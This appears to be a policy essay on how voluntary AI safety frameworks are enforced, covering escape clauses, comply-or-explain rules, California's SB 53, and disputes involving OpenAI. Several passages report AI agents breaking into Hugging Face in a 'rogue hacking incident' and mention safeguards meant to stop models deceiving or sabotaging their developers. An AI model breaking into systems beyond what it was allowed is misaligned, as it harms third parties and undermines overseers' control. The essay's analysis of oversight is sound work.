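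In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared pollution by members of a chemical industry self-regulation programme, which had no way to enforce its rules, with pollution by other chemical companies. Lenox told a student newspaper that they sampled 1,500 companies and allowed for differences in plant size and products. Members reduced their pollution significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions.

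Lenox's later paper discusses three problems that could produce such a result. One is adverse selection, which occurs when companies with poor records have the most to gain from a respectable label and so are the most eager to join. Another is moral hazard, which arises because outsiders see the label and not the effort behind it, so a company can reduce its effort once it has the label. The last is free riding, since every chemical company benefits when the industry's reputation improves, including those that did nothing to improve it.

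Members' slower improvement is evidence against the idea that membership made companies cleaner than their competitors, but it doesn't prove that members broke the code. Companies were not assigned to the programme at random, so members may have found it harder to cut pollution for reasons that plant size and products don't capture.

The chemical companies could keep the label while falling behind companies that had never claimed it, without leaving or announcing any disagreement. The banks that left their alliance at least gave up the right to advertise their membership, and their departures were public. A stable list of signatories is therefore poor evidence that a voluntary norm is working, and a norm with no open deviations may be working less well than one with several.

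Wang and colleagues found that the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4% on the White House commitments, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. They scored companies on published documents, whereas King and Lenox measured pollution, which may explain why the chemical result seems to be the opposite. Members of Responsible Care might also have looked better than their competitors if someone had graded them on their published policies.

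Researchers cannot yet repeat the chemical study for AI. American law required many chemical plants to report their toxic releases whether or not they belonged to the programme, so members and non-members could be compared on the same measure. There is no equivalent measure of how much danger each AI company creates. Most of the leading developers have also signed at least one of the same texts, which leaves very few non-signatories for comparison.

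The kind of harm also differs. A factory that neglects its filters releases measurably more pollution that same year, but a developer could neglect its safeguards against biological weapons for years without an attack. The developer's record would then look the same as a careful competitor's.

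## Rules that make open deviation accountable

A company willing to follow an agreement in most years may quit if one rule becomes very expensive in a bad year. Trade negotiators have long dealt with this problem by letting governments depart from their promises for a while. A government that has promised low tariffs may raise them temporarily if a surge of imports seriously harms a domestic industry. Trading partners that lose sales can ask for compensation, and may eventually raise their own tariffs if they don't get it.

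### Why a departure should have a price

B. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner modelled such escape clauses in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). Two governments repeatedly decide whether to keep their tariffs low. Each gains from the other's low tariffs but faces domestic pressure for protection that varies unpredictably. If the agreement allows no exceptions, a government under unusual pressure cheats, the other retaliates, and cooperation may collapse. An escape clause lets the first government raise its tariffs, accept an agreed penalty and stay in the agreement.

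The penalty for departing from a commitment should be large enough to prevent routine departures but small enough that a developer would rather pay it than quit. Suppose a developer has joined an agreement to run a safety test before every launch. The test usually costs it 2 units, but at one launch in ten it costs 12 because the delay would lose it a large contract. Membership is worth 10 units to the developer. If the agreement allows no departures, the developer will quit at the first expensive launch, because it would rather lose 10 than 12. If the penalty for skipping the test is 1, it will skip every time. If the penalty is between 2 and 10, it will run the test at the nine ordinary launches, pay the penalty at the expensive one and stay in the agreement.

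A developer that expects an expensive launch may also refuse to join an agreement with no exceptions. Rosendorff and Milner found that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach. In their model, governments that use an escape clause voluntarily accept a penalty because they want to preserve the agreement, so the international institution only has to confirm that they have done so. That is encouraging for AI, where no international body could force a developer to accept a penalty.

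But in trade, the partners who lose sales can receive the compensation, whereas a developer that skips a test endangers strangers, who receive nothing. Putting a price on a departure can also make it seem acceptable. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten Israeli day-care centres, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness at those six roughly doubled, and it stayed high after they dropped the fine. Parents apparently treated the fine as a fee for extra care. An escape clause therefore suits a test that one launch can do without better than it suits the last safeguard against a catastrophe.

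Existing competitor clauses impose almost no payments or delays on developers that deviate. OpenAI's clause sets four conditions for adjusting its requirements, but none of them requires a payment or a delay.

### Comply or explain

British company law has a less burdensome arrangement, in which a company may depart from a rule if it publicly explains why. The UK Corporate Governance Code, which grew out of a 1992 report on company boards, says, for example, that a chief executive should not become chair of the same company. Stock exchange rules require listed companies to comply with each provision of the Code or explain why they haven't. The explanation should give the background, a clear reason and the effect of the departure, along with the date by which the company expects to comply if the departure is temporary. Shareholders who dislike the explanation can vote against the directors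 or sell their shares.

*Corporate governance in the UK* (2010), by Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud, examined 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004 and found that compliance with the Code rose over time. However, companies that departed from the Code often gave standard explanations that told investors little, and shareholders did not seem to be policing them. In 2021 the Financial Reporting Council, which maintains the Code, published guidance on improving explanations because many were still poor.

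Arcot and Bruno studied the same companies in an earlier paper, *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All* (2007), and found that those departing from the Code for genuine reasons outperformed all the others. This is a reason to read a company's explanation rather than assume that any departure is a sign of bad management. It doesn't prove that the departures caused the good results, since well-run companies may simply write better explanations.

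It is harder to hold an AI developer accountable for its explanations, because the people most at risk from a missing safeguard often own no shares and cannot vote out the directors. Shareholders with money at stake tolerated empty explanations for years, so the general public is unlikely to get better ones without a regulator's help. Developers may also change a framework without explaining why, as xAI and Google did in 2025.

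### What the law requires when a framework changes

California has gone further than comply or explain. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53) requires large developers to comply with their own published frameworks. Its duties took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). A developer is large if it has trained or started to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

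The developer may still change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 sets no standard for the justification and requires no advance notice. On a natural reading, a company could loosen a rule, release a model the next day and publish its reasons four weeks later. But it would have to publish a transparency report by the launch, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outsiders were involved and what else it did to fulfil its framework.

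SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how a developer manages it, and about whether a large developer complies with its framework. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable in the circumstances. Employees who work on the most serious risks may report violations to the state, and the developer may not retaliate against them.

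Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. Even for the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. In Rosendorff and Milner's terms, a breach costs a company little and an amendment costs it almost nothing. A company that finds a rule inconvenient therefore has good reason to amend it rather than keep it and admit to breaking it once.

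New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish their safety protocols, follow them and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

In Europe, a company that signs the safety chapter of the code of practice agrees to attach a changelog to every update of its framework, explaining how and why the text has changed, and to give the AI Office the updated text within five business days. That deadline is shorter than California's for informing the public, but the European public is entitled only to a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based on the code and SB 53, has the developer reassess its framework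 at least once a year, and whenever a material change could undermine the framework or the developer's adherence to it.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks. In early February 2026, OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and classified it as "high" risk for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

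OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had put this reading in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests and that its internal experts agreed, but it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release.

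OpenAI published its interpretation only when it released the model, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company had always read the rule this way. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had read the relevant documents, said the criteria did not look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's good faith would not necessarily protect it, because SB 53 exempts misleading statements made in good faith but not failures to follow a framework. If the framework required the safeguards, OpenAI broke the law even if it sincerely misread the text. If the text was ambiguous, OpenAI has a much better defence, which gives other companies a reason to leave their own rules unclear.

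The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. As of December 2026, no public ruling or penalty over the model appears to have followed.

### Deceptive claims about safety

Older laws on deception also apply to voluntary commitments. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The agency has often used this power against companies that broke their published privacy policies. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' personal information without their consent, then rented it out. The company later rewrote its policy and applied the new text to information it had already collected, which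 the FTC treated as an unfair practice.

By analogy, a developer that advertises a safeguard it has stopped using risks a deception case. The risk is much lower if the developer announces that it will stop using the safeguard at the next launch. The law thus penalizes covert deviation more than open deviation, but it mainly protects consumers. A customer might show that a safety pledge influenced her choice of chatbot, whereas someone harmed by a weapon the chatbot helped to build may never have been a customer.

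States have similar laws, and some have begun to use them. In August 2026 a group of state attorneys general wrote in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI might have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection law, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He had been building an AI accountability programme since at least February, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026).

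The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI withheld from investigators detailed information about other incidents. No court has yet ruled on the dispute. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address it, including by publishing technical and independent reports (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

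The complaint's opening page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a role, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue over conduct that another statute forbids. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). At that rate, 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53, but California courts have sometimes counted a violation for every person who received a misleading claim. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices at issue and to change how it tests models, which could matter far more to a large developer than a fine.

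### When a commitment stops being voluntary

A rule can be treated as voluntary if the company could lawfully drop it without replacing it. In California, a large developer can no longer drop its whole framework, so having one is not voluntary. It can still drop a pledge to pause if it amends the framework and publishes a justification. The developer can therefore choose whether to keep the pledge, but must follow it until it amends the framework. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the law's requirements as little more than to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

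This arrangement could lead companies to promise less, because a developer risks a penalty for breaking a precise rule, but it is hard to prove that it broke a promise to take "appropriate" measures. The law requires a framework to describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment, but it doesn't require the approach to be good.

OpenAI now has two frameworks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework for the European code, while the older Preparedness Framework covers the company's own approach, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". The *Frontier Governance Framework* is the looser of the two. It sorts dangerous cyber abilities into three tiers but attaches no particular safeguard to any of them. OpenAI promises "appropriate" protections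 in general and says it "may" seek input from outside experts. The document contains few, if any, sentences as specific as the one behind the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

OpenAI reasonably explains that it keeps the two documents separate because they define catastrophic risk differently and because its own rules do not depend on the computing thresholds in the law. The separation may encourage ambitious promises, since the company can try out a strict rule in the Preparedness Framework with less fear of a fine. But if OpenAI breaks that rule, the state will find it harder to argue that the company violated its official framework. The state could respond that the official framework refers readers to the Preparedness Framework and describes the two "together" as OpenAI's practices. It could also use the ban on misleading statements, which covers anything a developer says about managing catastrophic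 risk, whichever document it appears in.

Two documents from one company do not establish that the law caused the caution. A better test would be to count the specific, checkable promises in each developer's frameworks before and after 2026 and see whether new ones appear only in the documents without legal force. Legal standards have also prompted some promises, such as those on harmful manipulation that followed the European code, although in its legal framework OpenAI still calls its approach to that risk "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release.

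Legislators could reduce the incentive to be vague by requiring some minimum content, so that a company cannot escape a duty by wording it loosely. Outside checks would also help. According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, an earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 so that the number of AI auditors could grow first. The final law does not require these audits. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked the state to strengthen it, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

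### A notice for one release

Suppose a large developer has pledged in its framework to put two filters on any model past its biological threshold, one that screens users' questions and one that screens the model's answers. Its new model has passed the threshold, but with this model the answer filter blocks a great deal of ordinary medical advice. The developer wants to offer the model to hospitals on 1 March 2027 with only the question filter, and publishes a notice on 1 February. The table shows what the notice would contain and compares it with SB 53.

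| Item | Text of the notice | What SB 53 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The framework requires filters on questions and answers. The company will release this model without the answer filter. | The company must publish the changed framework, but need not print the old rule beside the new one. |
| Reason | The filter blocks answers that doctors need, and the company cannot repair it before March. | The company must publish a justification within 30 days of the change. |
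| Evidence | The filter blocked 250 of 2,000 ordinary medical answers. The questions and results are attached. | The company need not publish evidence for its reason. |
| Added risk | Testers obtained dangerous help in 3 of 400 attempts with both filters, and in 11 of 400 without the answer filter. | The company must summarise its risk assessments, but need not compare the release with the one it had pledged. |
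| Substitute measures | Only 40 hospitals that the company has checked may use the model. Staff will review suspicious conversations within an hour. | The company must describe how it applies safeguards and what it did to fulfil its framework. It need not replace the one it dropped. |
| Outside review | Government testers repeated the attacks and succeeded in 14 of 400 attempts. Their statement is attached. | The company must disclose how far outsiders were involved, which may be not at all. |
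| Expiry date | The exception ends on 31 May 2027. If the filter is not ready by then, the company will withdraw the model. | The company need not set a date. |

The reason is the only part of the notice that is fully required. The notice gives a month's warning, which SB 53 does not require. The European code would add a changelog for the AI Office. The code also generally calls for independent evaluators to test such a model before release, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company cannot find qualified testers.

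The comparison of risks is the most useful part for an outsider judging the release. Without the answer filter, attacks succeed nearly four times as often, and the government testers did slightly better than the company's own. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many people with bad intentions could reach the model through 40 hospitals, so the restriction on customers matters as much as the filter. If the company later opened the model to everyone, its own figures would be evidence against that decision. The company may leave out details that would help attackers, since SB 53 allows redactions for public safety, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why.

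If the framework still requires both filters on 1 March, the developer breaks the law by releasing the model with one, even if it publishes an excellent notice. It has to amend the framework first. SB 53 has no procedure for temporary exceptions, so the developer could comply just as easily by permanently removing the second filter from the framework.

The developer can, however, write the exception and its end date into the framework. Setting a date is voluntary, but the developer must then comply with it, and the attorney general could sue if the model were still in use without the filter on 1 June. The developer could avoid this by amending the framework again in May, but it would then have to publish another justification, and anyone could count how often it had extended an exception it had called temporary.
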